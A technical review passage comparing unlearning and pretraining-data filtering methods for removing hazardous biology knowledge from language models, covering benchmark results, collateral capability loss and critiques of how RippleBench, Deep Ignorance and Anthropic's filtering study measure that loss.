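| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing, immunoglobulin E |
| 500 and above | Lists of films, Berkeley DB (a database program) |

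Rhinoviruses cause most common colds, so a model that did badly at ranks 50 to 100 would assist a family doctor poorly. But the same rank can indicate different degrees of relatedness for different seeds. Wikipedia has so many articles about influenza that the one at rank 400 may still be closely related, while a sparsely covered subject may have no related articles left by rank 50. Ambiguous names can also produce unrelated matches, as with the herbicide Agent Orange, whose closest match is an album of the same name.

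### Eight methods on one model

The unlearned models came from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), who made them for *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and removed hazardous biology with RMU and seven other methods:

- GradDiff (Gradient Difference) trains the model to predict hazardous text badly while still predicting other text well.
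- RepNoise (Representation Noising) makes the model's activations on hazardous text resemble random noise.
- ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to respond as a model ignorant of the subject would.
- RMU+LAT runs RMU while an adversary tampers with the model's activations, so that the removal has to hold up under attack.
- RR (Representation Rerouting) turns the activations on hazardous text towards directions unrelated to their original ones.
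- PB&J (PullBack & proJect) finds the directions in the activations that carry the unwanted concepts and projects them out.
- TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) simulates attempts to retrain the model on the removed subject and adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail.

Che and colleagues scored the models on WMDP-Bio and on three tests of general ability: MMLU, MT-Bench and AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams. For each method, they reported the saved version that best balanced removal and general ability.

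| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 64% | 41% | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 52% | 32% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 54% | 31% | 1.2 |
| RMU | 26% | 59% | 42% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 59% | 37% | 7.1 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 60% | 39% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 59% | 37% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 61% | 44% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 63% | 40% | 7.8 |

On RippleBench, the original Llama model does about equally well at every distance from the seed topics, so the questions don't get harder or easier further out. GradDiff and TAR did the most damage. In an early draft of the paper, which used fewer questions, Rinberg and colleagues found that both methods lowered accuracy on the seed topics by over 25% and that accuracy stayed low at every distance. Che and colleagues note that the GradDiff and TAR models often struggled to write fluently, and the models' MT-Bench grades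 are close to the minimum of 1. Their low accuracy probably has little to do with biology, since models this damaged will do badly on questions about any subject.

ELM had a much better profile, with accuracy that fell sharply near the seeds and recovered smoothly with distance from them. RR and PB&J stayed close to the original model's accuracy on distant topics.

RMU's rank is harder to determine because Rinberg and colleagues published the curves as charts, without a table of values. The key to the chart in the early draft seems to list the methods from most to least accurate: PB&J, RR, ELM, RMU+LAT, RepNoise, RMU, TAR and GradDiff. If so, RMU damaged related knowledge more than any other method that left the model able to hold a conversation.

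ELM appears to have done less harm to related topics than RMU and RepNoise, but this difference would not have shown up on MMLU, where all three scored 59%.

GradDiff's stronger removal comes with wider damage, but this tradeoff does not hold for every method. RR lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 26%, the same score as RMU, and left distant topics nearly untouched. So at least some of RMU's side effects come from how it works, and removing the knowledge by other means would not cause them.

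### Other models and stages of training

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on three more models to check whether the curves were specific to Llama. They ran ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a reduced-precision version of Yi-34B, and RMU on Zephyr-7B. Each method's curve was nearly identical across models, both in its height near the seeds and in how quickly accuracy recovered. They conclude that the ripple curve is a property of the unlearning method and depends little on the model.

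That conclusion is reasonable for ELM, which was tested on four models from four families. It rests on two models for RMU and on one for the other six methods. If the pattern holds generally, developers could choose a method by testing it on a small, cheap model first. Only one of the models, Yi-34B, has more than 8 billion parameters, so it is a guess whether the pattern extends to models of commercial size.

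The damage also depends on when training stops. Che and colleagues saved eight evenly spaced versions of each model during unlearning. With RMU, accuracy on neighbouring topics fell steadily from each version to the next. With ELM, it fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, and GradDiff followed a similar pattern. Stopping RMU early will therefore preserve more knowledge of these topics, while stopping ELM early may leave the model near its lowest accuracy on them. Differences in stopping point could help explain why laboratories that ran RMU on the same Zephyr model reported such different MMLU losses.

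### The gap between hazard questions and their neighbours

After unlearning, the Llama models scored between 24% and 32% on WMDP-Bio, which is close to chance. With most methods, they did much better on questions about the closest Wikipedia neighbours. Rinberg and colleagues call this difference the "bomb-next-door" gap. In the early draft, a gap appeared even at distance 0, where the new questions cover the same topics as the WMDP questions.

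They mainly explain this by arguing that current methods suppress particular wording more than they change the underlying concepts. They also note that some neighbouring topics share only a name, such as the mole in chemistry and the mole in zoology. If the first explanation is right, unlearning removes less adjacent knowledge than the collapse in WMDP scores would suggest, but it also provides less protection. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an attacker could use a ripple curve to look for nearby topics that the unlearning barely affected.

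The gap has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the two sets of questions may test different levels of knowledge. WMDP tests expert knowledge, while RippleBench draws on the most important facts in an encyclopaedia article. If a model can no longer explain how to handle anthrax in a laboratory but can still state that a bacterium causes it, unlearning has removed roughly what the developer wanted to remove. If this explanation is right, the gap is partly a sign that the unlearning was precise.

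The other concerns the answer letters. Claude made B or C the correct answer in 82% of the RippleBench questions (B in 37.6% and C in 44.1%). Suppose unlearning leaves a model knowing nothing about a topic, and it falls back on choosing evenly between B and C. It would then score

$$\frac{37.6\% + 44.1\%}{2} \approx 41\%$$

on RippleBench, against 25% on a test with evenly spread answers. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance doesn't affect the curves, because the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. That would be true if unlearning never changed a model's preference for certain letters, but it might well do so, particularly in models that have lost their fluency. Shuffling the answer options and running the test again would settle the matter cheaply.

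The mild losses among close neighbours are also hard to reconcile with the 2024 experiment in which RMU reduced Zephyr's virology score to chance. Averaging may explain some of the difference. The seeds include polyvinylpyrrolidone, a common polymer, and the seventh-closest article to the one on the 2001 anthrax attacks is about a data leak at the genetic testing company 23andMe. An average over near neighbours therefore mixes core virology with subjects that one would not expect biology unlearning to affect. A curve restricted to the virology seeds could show much larger losses.

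### Weaknesses in the distances and the questions

The most striking result, long-range damage, may be partly an artifact of how articles are counted. One Wikipedia article can be a neighbour of many seeds, and the average question appears at nearly eight different distances. Che and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology as a whole, not one seed at a time. The article on herd immunity is hundreds of places away from influenza B, but it could be right beside a seed about vaccines. Any loss on herd immunity would then count as distant damage for the first seed and close damage for the second. Counting each article only at its shortest distance would fix this. Rinberg and colleagues mention that option but averaged over every appearance for simplicity. Until someone tries it, the evidence that unlearning harms unrelated knowledge is weaker than the curves make it look. GradDiff and TAR are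 exceptions, because their low general scores show the harm independently.

Rinberg and colleagues also compared the benchmark's ranking with human judgment, collecting over 5,200 responses from 61 online workers. The workers were asked which of two articles was closer to a topic. When one article was among the ten nearest and the other was distant, they agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time. When both were distant, they agreed no more often than chance. People can therefore tell near articles from distant ones, but may not see a difference between rank 300 and rank 700.

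In another experiment, workers answered 71% to 76% of the questions correctly when they could see the facts behind them, and 46% to 48% when they couldn't, so the questions do depend on the facts. But workers who could see the facts still missed about a quarter, which suggests either carelessness or a fair number of badly written questions. Most of the biology is too specialised for the public, so workers saw only the biology questions that a language model had rated easy, and the experiment provides little evidence about the harder ones.

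Faulty questions add noise to scores both before and after unlearning, so they are more likely to hide damage than to make it appear where there is none. A more basic limitation is that recalling facts from Wikipedia is a small part of what a biologist would want from a model. After unlearning, a model could answer every question about rhinoviruses correctly and still be worse than before at interpreting an experiment on them, and no multiple-choice test of facts would detect this.

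### Damage from removing ordinary subjects

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) found a similar decline with distance when they unlearned ordinary subjects and measured perplexity instead of quiz scores. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately and measured the effect on three layers of text: the forget set (L1), other passages from the same cluster (L2) and passages from the other nine clusters (L3).

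The measure is perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave average ratios of 5.20 for L1, 3.80 for L2 and 2.42 for L3. The order was the same for the other model tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and for all three unlearning methods.

To express how much damage leaks out of the forget set, Su and colleagues divide the logarithm of the ratio on other text by the logarithm of the ratio on the forget set:

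$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on other text})}{\log(\text{perplexity ratio on the forget set})}$$

A value of 0 means that unlearning did not harm the model's performance on the other text, and 1 means that it harmed it as much as on the target text. The Llama averages are about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for unrelated subjects, so the unlearning was very imprecise. Gradient ascent has no retain term to protect other knowledge, so these results are close to a worst case. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, raised perplexity on the forget set itself by only 5% to 65%.

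Su and colleagues also gave the Llama models a multiple-choice quiz on the same passages:

| Text | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set (L1) | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject (L2) | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects (L3) | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The accuracy losses come in the same order but are much smaller than the perplexities suggest. On unrelated subjects, perplexity more than doubled while accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The model became far worse at predicting the exact words of a passage but retained most of its content. Studies that measure the damage from removal by perplexity or loss alone may therefore overstate how much usable knowledge a model has lost, at least after a method as crude as gradient ascent. Gradient ascent also achieved little, since the model still correctly answered more than half of the quiz questions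 on the removed passages.

The amount of damage depended on which passages the researchers removed, even when they kept every training setting fixed. For Llama under gradient ascent, Su and colleagues report a 2.15-fold difference in damage between the highest and lowest of the 100 forget sets. They also give 2.15 as the ratio between the L1 and L3 averages (5.20 divided by 2.42), so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

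They then tried to predict the leakage before unlearning, using only measurements of the text such as passage length, variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning. The best single predictor was the distance between the average meaning of the forget set and that of the other text, with more damage when the two were closer. On subjects left out of the predictor's training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage reached 0.93 for gradient ascent and was at least 0.51 for NPO, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A separate comparison in the same paper gives only 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama under what the paper describes as the same procedure, so the predictor's accuracy is unclear. Even a rough ranking would let a developer compare several candidate sets of hazardous documents and discard those likely to do the most harm to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, without running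 unlearning on each.

None of the 100 forget sets was designed to contain hazardous knowledge, and Su and colleagues did not test RMU or any other method that redirects activations. Their results support the general claim that unlearning does less damage to knowledge more distant from the forget set, but their numbers can't be used to estimate how much capability a model would lose if bioweapons knowledge were removed.

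### Filtered models

Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind for a model trained on filtered data. Rinberg and colleagues say that their framework could also measure changes made in pretraining, but they tested only unlearning. Such an audit would take little new work, because researchers have publicly released models trained with and without hazardous biology documents, and the RippleBench questions already exist.

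The curve might look quite different for filtering, which does not disturb weights that other topics share with the target. If a filter removed articles on rhinoviruses along with those on weaponised influenza, the curve would show a loss at ranks 50 to 100 and little beyond. A developer could trace that loss to the discarded documents and adjust the filter before the next training run.

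## Paired models trained with and without hazardous documents

The most direct way to measure how much ability filtering removes is to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Any difference in ability should then come from the missing documents. Two groups published such comparisons in August 2025. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did the same for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The filtered models lost between a third and a half of their above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice hazard questions, but little or nothing on general benchmarks. Neither group reported a separate score for virology, where unlearning did some of its worst damage.

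The two models also need equal amounts of training. Filtering leaves less text, and unless researchers make up the difference, the comparison can't separate the effect of the missing subject from the effect of less training. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered documents from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair saw the same number. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the remaining data for slightly more than one pass.

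### The Deep Ignorance filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion made up a final stage called annealing. Half of them came from fresh web pages, and the rest came mostly from academic papers, Wikipedia articles and worked examples of following instructions.

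Their first filter is a keyword blocklist. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from the hazardous biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP, then discard terms unrelated to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of them.

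The second filter is a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads only the documents the blocklist has flagged and estimates the probability that each is hazardous. They preferred removing too much to missing something hazardous, so they set the threshold at 0.0105, which meant a document could be removed if its estimated probability was just over 1%.

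The two main filtered models differ only in the final stage:

- The strong filter uses the blocklist alone throughout. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the final-stage documents.
- The weak filter also uses the blocklist alone in pretraining, but adds the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

Filtering added at most 0.83% to the compute used for training, in the version that used the classifier in both stages. About 70% of that went on preparation, mainly using Llama to write and label example documents. Running the classifier over the flagged text took only about 0.25% of the training compute. This share should fall for larger models, because they need more computation per token while the classifier does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high cost, filtering errors and harm to data quality among the difficulties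 of filtering large datasets, and these results suggest that the cost of computation is the smallest of the three.

### How much harmless text the blocklist removed

On a labelled test set, the Deep Ignorance blocklist alone had 44% precision at 98% recall, figures that Shilov and colleagues attribute to the classifier. The test set was very unlike the web, with more than a third of its 30,330 documents hazardous by the study's definition. Its ordinary web documents were included because the blocklist had already flagged them, so the test could not detect hazardous web pages that the blocklist missed. O'Brien and colleagues never measured either filter's accuracy on the training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

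The classifier's training data, however, allows a rough estimate of how many harmless documents the blocklist removed. Llama labelled about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and classified about 8,500 of them (11%) as containing the targeted knowledge. It was instructed to count borderline cases as hazardous, so the true share could be lower. The blocklist removed about 34.5 million documents from pretraining. If 11% of them contained the targeted knowledge, some 30 million were harmless.

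The blocklist makes this plausible because its terms include "bioinformatics", "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "Taq DNA polymerase", a common laboratory enzyme for copying DNA. Two such terms are enough for the filter to remove a paper, so it must have removed a lot of ordinary immunology and molecular biology.

Adding the classifier helped less than one might hope. O'Brien and colleagues printed a few randomly chosen documents that the weak filter had removed from the final stage. They included a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of immune cells in lung transplants, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, the Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting .NET software from reverse engineering. The sample is small, but hardly any of these documents would interest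 someone planning an attack.

### Multiple-choice and cloze tests

WMDP's four-option biology questions are easier to guess than they should be. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three language models given only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. A filtered model could therefore score well above chance without knowing any of the biology.

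They dealt with this in two ways. For the robust multiple-choice version, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the cloze version, the model never sees the options side by side. The software puts the question $q$ to the model four times, each time followed by a different answer $a$, and computes

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\log p(a \mid q)}{\text{length of } a}$$

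where $p(a \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer's exact words. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length stops short answers from winning merely because they contain fewer words to predict. Some questions make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and dropping them left 1,076.

Cloze questions are harder because a model can't compare the options and eliminate the implausible ones. The resulting lower scores also leave less room to measure a loss. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scores 53% on the full WMDP biology test but 36% on the cloze version, so filtering could lower its cloze score by only 11 points before it reached chance (25%). Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much better-trained model of similar size, scores 72% on the full test and 46% on the cloze version.

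Removing documents might also have left the filtered models less practised at taking multiple-choice tests. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions, which had first been screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them stayed the same. The filtered model's lower score therefore reflects missing knowledge rather than less practice with the test format.

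### Results for the 6.9-billion-parameter models

General ability was measured with MMLU and three other tests. PIQA covers common sense about physical objects, LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the description published with the unfiltered model by the research group that led the study, gives these scores:

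| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 55.3% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 76.5% | 45.8% | 50.5% |
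| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 76.2% | 51.9% | 54.9% |

The measured loss of hazardous knowledge depends on the question format. On cloze questions, the strongly filtered model scored at chance, and the weakly filtered model kept 16% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy. On the robust multiple-choice questions, they kept 58% and 50% respectively. EleutherAI writes in its account of the study that filtering reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to near chance, but this is true only of the cloze version.

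A filtered model might still do fairly well on the multiple-choice questions because ordinary biology helps it rule out wrong answers. If so, part of its score reflects adjacent knowledge that filtering left intact. The model might also have learned the targeted facts from documents that the filter missed. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

The weak filter lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 points and the strong filter by 1.7, so the strongly filtered model kept 91% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy. Scores on PIQA and HellaSwag hardly changed. The weakly filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one on LAMBADA, but this is almost certainly noise. The unfiltered model's own LAMBADA score fell from 63% to 47% during the final stage of training, so the score varies widely for reasons unrelated to filtering. LAMBADA also accounts for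 nearly all of the weakly filtered model's apparent gain in the four-benchmark average, from 56.1% to 57.9%. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0% for the unfiltered model, 59.2% for the weak filter and 58.3% for the strong one.

The extra-weak filter used the classifier in both stages with a threshold of 0.5, and removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of those in the final stage. Averaged over the two WMDP versions, it still achieved about 60% of the strong filter's reduction in score, while discarding about a ninth as many pretraining documents. The documents that the classifier was most confident about evidently contained much of the hazardous knowledge. Achieving the other 40% of the reduction required removing a much broader range of biology documents.

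The last two rows allow a rare comparison of filtering with unlearning on the same base model. Circuit breaking, listed as RR among the eight methods Che and colleagues tested, lowered the multiple-choice hazard score further than either filter did. On its own it also lowered the HellaSwag score by five points, and the version with adversarial training lowered the MMLU score by 2.2 points. The losses in general capability from filtering and unlearning were therefore similar in size, and the weak filter's was the smallest. The hazardous knowledge was much harder to restore by further training after filtering than after unlearning, although a filtered model could still use hazardous information in its prompt.

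### What happened to ordinary biology

O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into two parts to check whether filtering damaged knowledge close to what it was meant to remove. One part contains high-school and college biology, and the other contains 53 of the 57 subjects, with all biology left out. They excluded virology and medical genetics from both parts because those subjects overlap too much with what WMDP tests.

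Excluding virology removes the subject where unintended capability loss is most likely. The exclusion is understandable, because a successful filter will lower the virology score and nobody could say how much of the drop was intended. However, a test limited to high-school and college biology would also have missed the collapse in virology in the 2024 unlearning experiment.

The paper gives the results for the two parts only in a bar chart, which shows only minor effects. O'Brien has since said that filtering did not notably degrade MMLU biology. The paper itself makes the narrower claim that filtering caused no observed loss in *unrelated* capabilities.

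The biology test may miss a moderate loss. It has 454 questions, so the standard error is 2.3 points for a model that answers about half of them correctly. A real loss of four or five points could easily go unnoticed, though five points would be a fifth of such a model's above-chance accuracy. The test is also multiple-choice, and on the hazard questions, filtering looked far more damaging in cloze form than in multiple-choice form. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish a cloze version of the biology test, and comparing cloze scores for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice scores for harmless knowledge would exaggerate the filter's precision.

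Any loss in medical knowledge is even harder to judge, because MMLU's questions on clinical knowledge and professional medicine are in the part labelled as having no biology. The score for that part is an average over 53 subjects, which would hide most of a loss in these two.

Some of the good results probably come from replacing the removed text. Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents includes 100 on biology, and a filter discards 60 of those. If the developer fills the gap with random documents from what is left, only about 43 of the new 1,000 will be on biology. If the developer instead repeats the 40 surviving biology documents until each appears two and a half times on average, the model still trains on as much biology as before, but from a narrower range of material.

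O'Brien and colleagues did something close to this in the final stage of the weakly filtered model. They replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, mostly harmless texts on related subjects. The classifier had approved 4.4% of the final-stage documents and rejected 4.96%, so the model must have trained on the average approved document about twice. The strong filter discarded everything the blocklist flagged, so it left no such documents to use as replacements.

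O'Brien later remarked that replacing the removed text with extra general biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge, which implies that some loss remained. Nobody has published a comparison of two filtered models that differ only in the replacement text, which would show how much loss the replacement prevented. The closest available comparison is between the strongly and weakly filtered models, which had identical pretraining. The weakly filtered model scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU, but it had also lost fewer documents in the final stage, so replacement may explain only part of the difference.

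A developer could copy this method cheaply. It would help least in the subjects closest to the hazardous material, because the filter leaves few documents there to repeat.

### Anthropic's comparison

Chen and colleagues started by comparing several ways of detecting harmful documents:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules on what counts as harmful;
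- a "canary" model trained on harmful text, which flags a document if it predicts the words much better than an ordinary model does;
- fastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at single words and pairs of words;
- a search for the names of dangerous substances and similar items.

They graded everything except the name search by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

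These scores did not predict how well the filters would work. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they made some by having Claude answer WMDP questions for the harmful set and MMLU chemistry and biology questions for the harmless set. When they filtered real training data, adding the Claude classifier as a second step after the small model made the filtering less effective. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazard questions than a model trained without any filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Adding the name search made no consistent difference, so they used the small model alone.

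They then trained pairs of models at different thresholds and plotted the loss of hazardous knowledge against the loss of harmless ability. They chose between the filters by their effect on natural science (MMLU's chemistry and biology questions), which aggressive filtering harmed most. With the chosen filter, they saw no apparent harm to natural science, general MMLU, prose or code.

Mathematics scores fell at some thresholds and rose at others. Removing documents about weapons has no obvious way of improving a model's arithmetic, so the swings are probably random. If so, two models can differ by this much by chance, and a real loss of the same size would be indistinguishable from noise.

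With a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the hazard questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which reduces above-chance accuracy by one third. Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points. If that margin is one standard error, the above-chance reduction lies between 22% and 44%, before allowing for variation between training runs.

The same proportional cut would leave a more knowledgeable model with a good deal of hazardous knowledge. Yi-34B, which started at 75% on the biology questions in the 2024 unlearning experiment, would still score 58%. Removing most of that knowledge would require a stricter threshold, and performance in natural science began to decline at stricter thresholds.

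Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized and do not report how much text the filter removed. They checked some flagged documents by hand and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, but they give no error rate. They present scores on harmless tasks as charts and state that none fell significantly. This makes their study weaker evidence than Deep Ignorance, whose models anyone can download and test. Their study still adds results from a second group, which used a different filter and tried to remove a wider range of knowledge. Anthropic also had no obvious reason to make the method look good, and has since become more doubtful about it.

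### The size of loss these studies could detect

Training is expensive, so researchers tend to train each version of a model once. All the Deep Ignorance pretraining took place under a $476,000 computing contract. With one run per version, researchers can't tell how much two models trained on the same data would differ if they had different random starting points.

The scores from before the final stage suggest that the difference may be considerable. The unfiltered model then scored 42.8% on MMLU, the strongly filtered model 43.5%, and the weakly filtered model, whose data at this stage had gone through both the blocklist and the classifier, 41.0%. The model that had lost the most text scored highest. If filtering lowers scores at all, this order must be partly due to chance, and chance then accounts for a point or two on MMLU.

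The paper reports two different MMLU losses for the same weakly filtered model and does not explain the difference. The loss is 0.1 points in the main results but a full point in a separate table, where the unfiltered model scores 45.7% and the weakly filtered one 44.7%. All five filtered models in the main results score below the unfiltered one on MMLU, which suggests a small real loss. But all five are compared with the same unfiltered model, so if that model scored high by chance, every comparison would overstate the loss.

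So the pairs rule out a general loss of more than about three points on MMLU, at this scale and for these filters, but they can't distinguish a loss of one point from none. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the study, goes further. It describes as surprising how little harm came from discarding nearly a tenth of the data, and concludes that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. That is reasonable advice if general benchmarks are the concern, but the study has no numbers that could support it for immunology or virology.

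The tests also include no research tasks, such as planning an experiment or finding the flaw in a protocol. These models could not have done such tasks with or without a filter, because they had no training in following instructions and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. The models had barely learned college biology, so they had little of that knowledge to lose. In the 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect. The version that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the same scores but omits this warning from its list of limitations.

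Both groups also tailored their filters to the test. O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist from the papers on which the WMDP questions were based, and Chen and colleagues chose their classifier by how well it separated answers to WMDP questions from answers to MMLU questions. This probably makes the filters look more precise than they would be against hazardous knowledge that no public benchmark covers.

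### Paired runs since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a larger pair of language models trained with and without hazardous documents. In the paired runs of 2026, Rathi and Radford removed single tokens rather than whole documents, and Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral sequences. Because of the expense, Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, which they say lowers their confidence in the differences between models of different sizes.

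It is therefore unknown whether the small loss of capability carries over to models of commercial size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two relevant unanswered questions. One is whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering. If a large model can learn a fact from a single mention, a filter has to catch nearly every mention, so it will also remove more harmless text. The other is whether filtering one subject has substantial unintended effects on another.

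Larger developers may also find the discarded text harder to replace. The Deep Ignorance models repeated only about a tenth of their data, and earlier research found that returns from repetition diminish only after about four passes. A developer that has already repeated the available biology papers several times will gain little from repeating those left after filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studied filters for quality rather than safety, found that the best filter for language models can be no filter. A developer with more computing power than fresh text has a use for almost every document, including mediocre ones.

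## Filtering single tokens, and how the cost changes with model size

The filters in Deep Ignorance and Anthropic's study kept or discarded whole documents. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford published a method that filters single tokens instead. For the same reduction in a model's knowledge of the unwanted subject, it did less damage to the model's knowledge of a related subject. They also trained models of several sizes and found that filtering removed more of the unwanted knowledge from the larger ones.

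Rathi and Radford removed medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Models small enough to train many times score near chance on WMDP with or without a filter, but they do learn some medicine. Biology was the adjacent subject to keep. Rathi and Radford counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry, health policy or non-medical genetics. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages chosen for their educational value.

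### Masking and removing tokens

Medical information is widely scattered. Rathi and Radford found that about 23% of FineWeb-Edu documents contain no medical tokens, 37% are more than one-tenth medical, and the remaining 40% mention medicine in passing. A document filter must either keep these passing mentions or discard a lot of unrelated text. Even the documents their document-level classifier flagged, 18% of the total, were only half medical, so removing them discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text.

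A token filter marks the medical words and leaves the rest of the document alone. In this invented sentence, the marked words are in bold:

> The expedition lost two weeks when its cook developed **appendicitis and needed surgery**, and by then the river had frozen.

In loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence, but training ignores its predictions for the bold words, so nothing adjusts the weights to make those words more probable. In token removal, a placeholder also hides the words themselves:

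> The expedition lost two weeks when its cook developed ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢, and by then the river had frozen.

With masking, the model still has "appendicitis" in its context when it predicts the words that follow, and can learn something about appendicitis from them. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters. Its experiments corrupted known tokens in the training text in a predictable way, and masking the loss on those tokens repaired none of the damage, because the model still used them as context for later predictions. Those tokens were noise rather than unwanted knowledge, but the same mechanism would explain why Rathi and Radford got their largest effects from removal.

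### Finding the medical tokens

People rarely label text word by word, so Rathi and Radford got their labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They used a published one for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. One language model described each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. Rathi and Radford then dropped the features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600.

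They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above the mean). They then labelled any neighbouring token as medical if at least one feature responded to it at all, and repeated this step until the labels stopped changing, so as to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

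Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire training collection would have taken too much compute, so the researchers labelled a sample and trained a smaller classifier on it. The classifier combines two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading forwards and the other backwards, so it can judge a word by the text before and after it. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, against 0.812 for a standard general-purpose model.

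### How compute slowdown grows with model size

Rathi and Radford first compared filtering methods over a wide range of strictness, because any filter does little damage if it removes very little. They trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens, and plotted loss on medical text against loss on biology. For the same rise in medical loss, token filtering raised biology loss less than document filtering did.

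Filtered and unfiltered models were then trained at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the compute slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

The slowdown grows with size because filtered models improve more slowly at medicine as they get more compute. Suppose that unfiltered models follow $\ell = aC^{-\beta}$ on medical text and filtered ones follow $\ell = bC^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ smaller than $\beta$. Setting the two losses equal gives the slowdown for a filtered model trained with compute $C$:

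$$S = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\gamma/\beta}$$

The exponent on $C$ is positive, so the slowdown $S$ keeps rising as compute increases. If $\gamma$ were half of $\beta$, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply $S$ by ten.

A slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. If training text grows in proportion to model size, which is common practice, compute grows with the square of model size. The equivalent unfiltered model would then have about $1{,}816 / \sqrt{7{,}000} \approx 22$ million parameters. For document filtering, it would have about 330 million. Since 22 million is well below the smallest model in the series, the exact figure is sensitive to how loss behaves in very small models.

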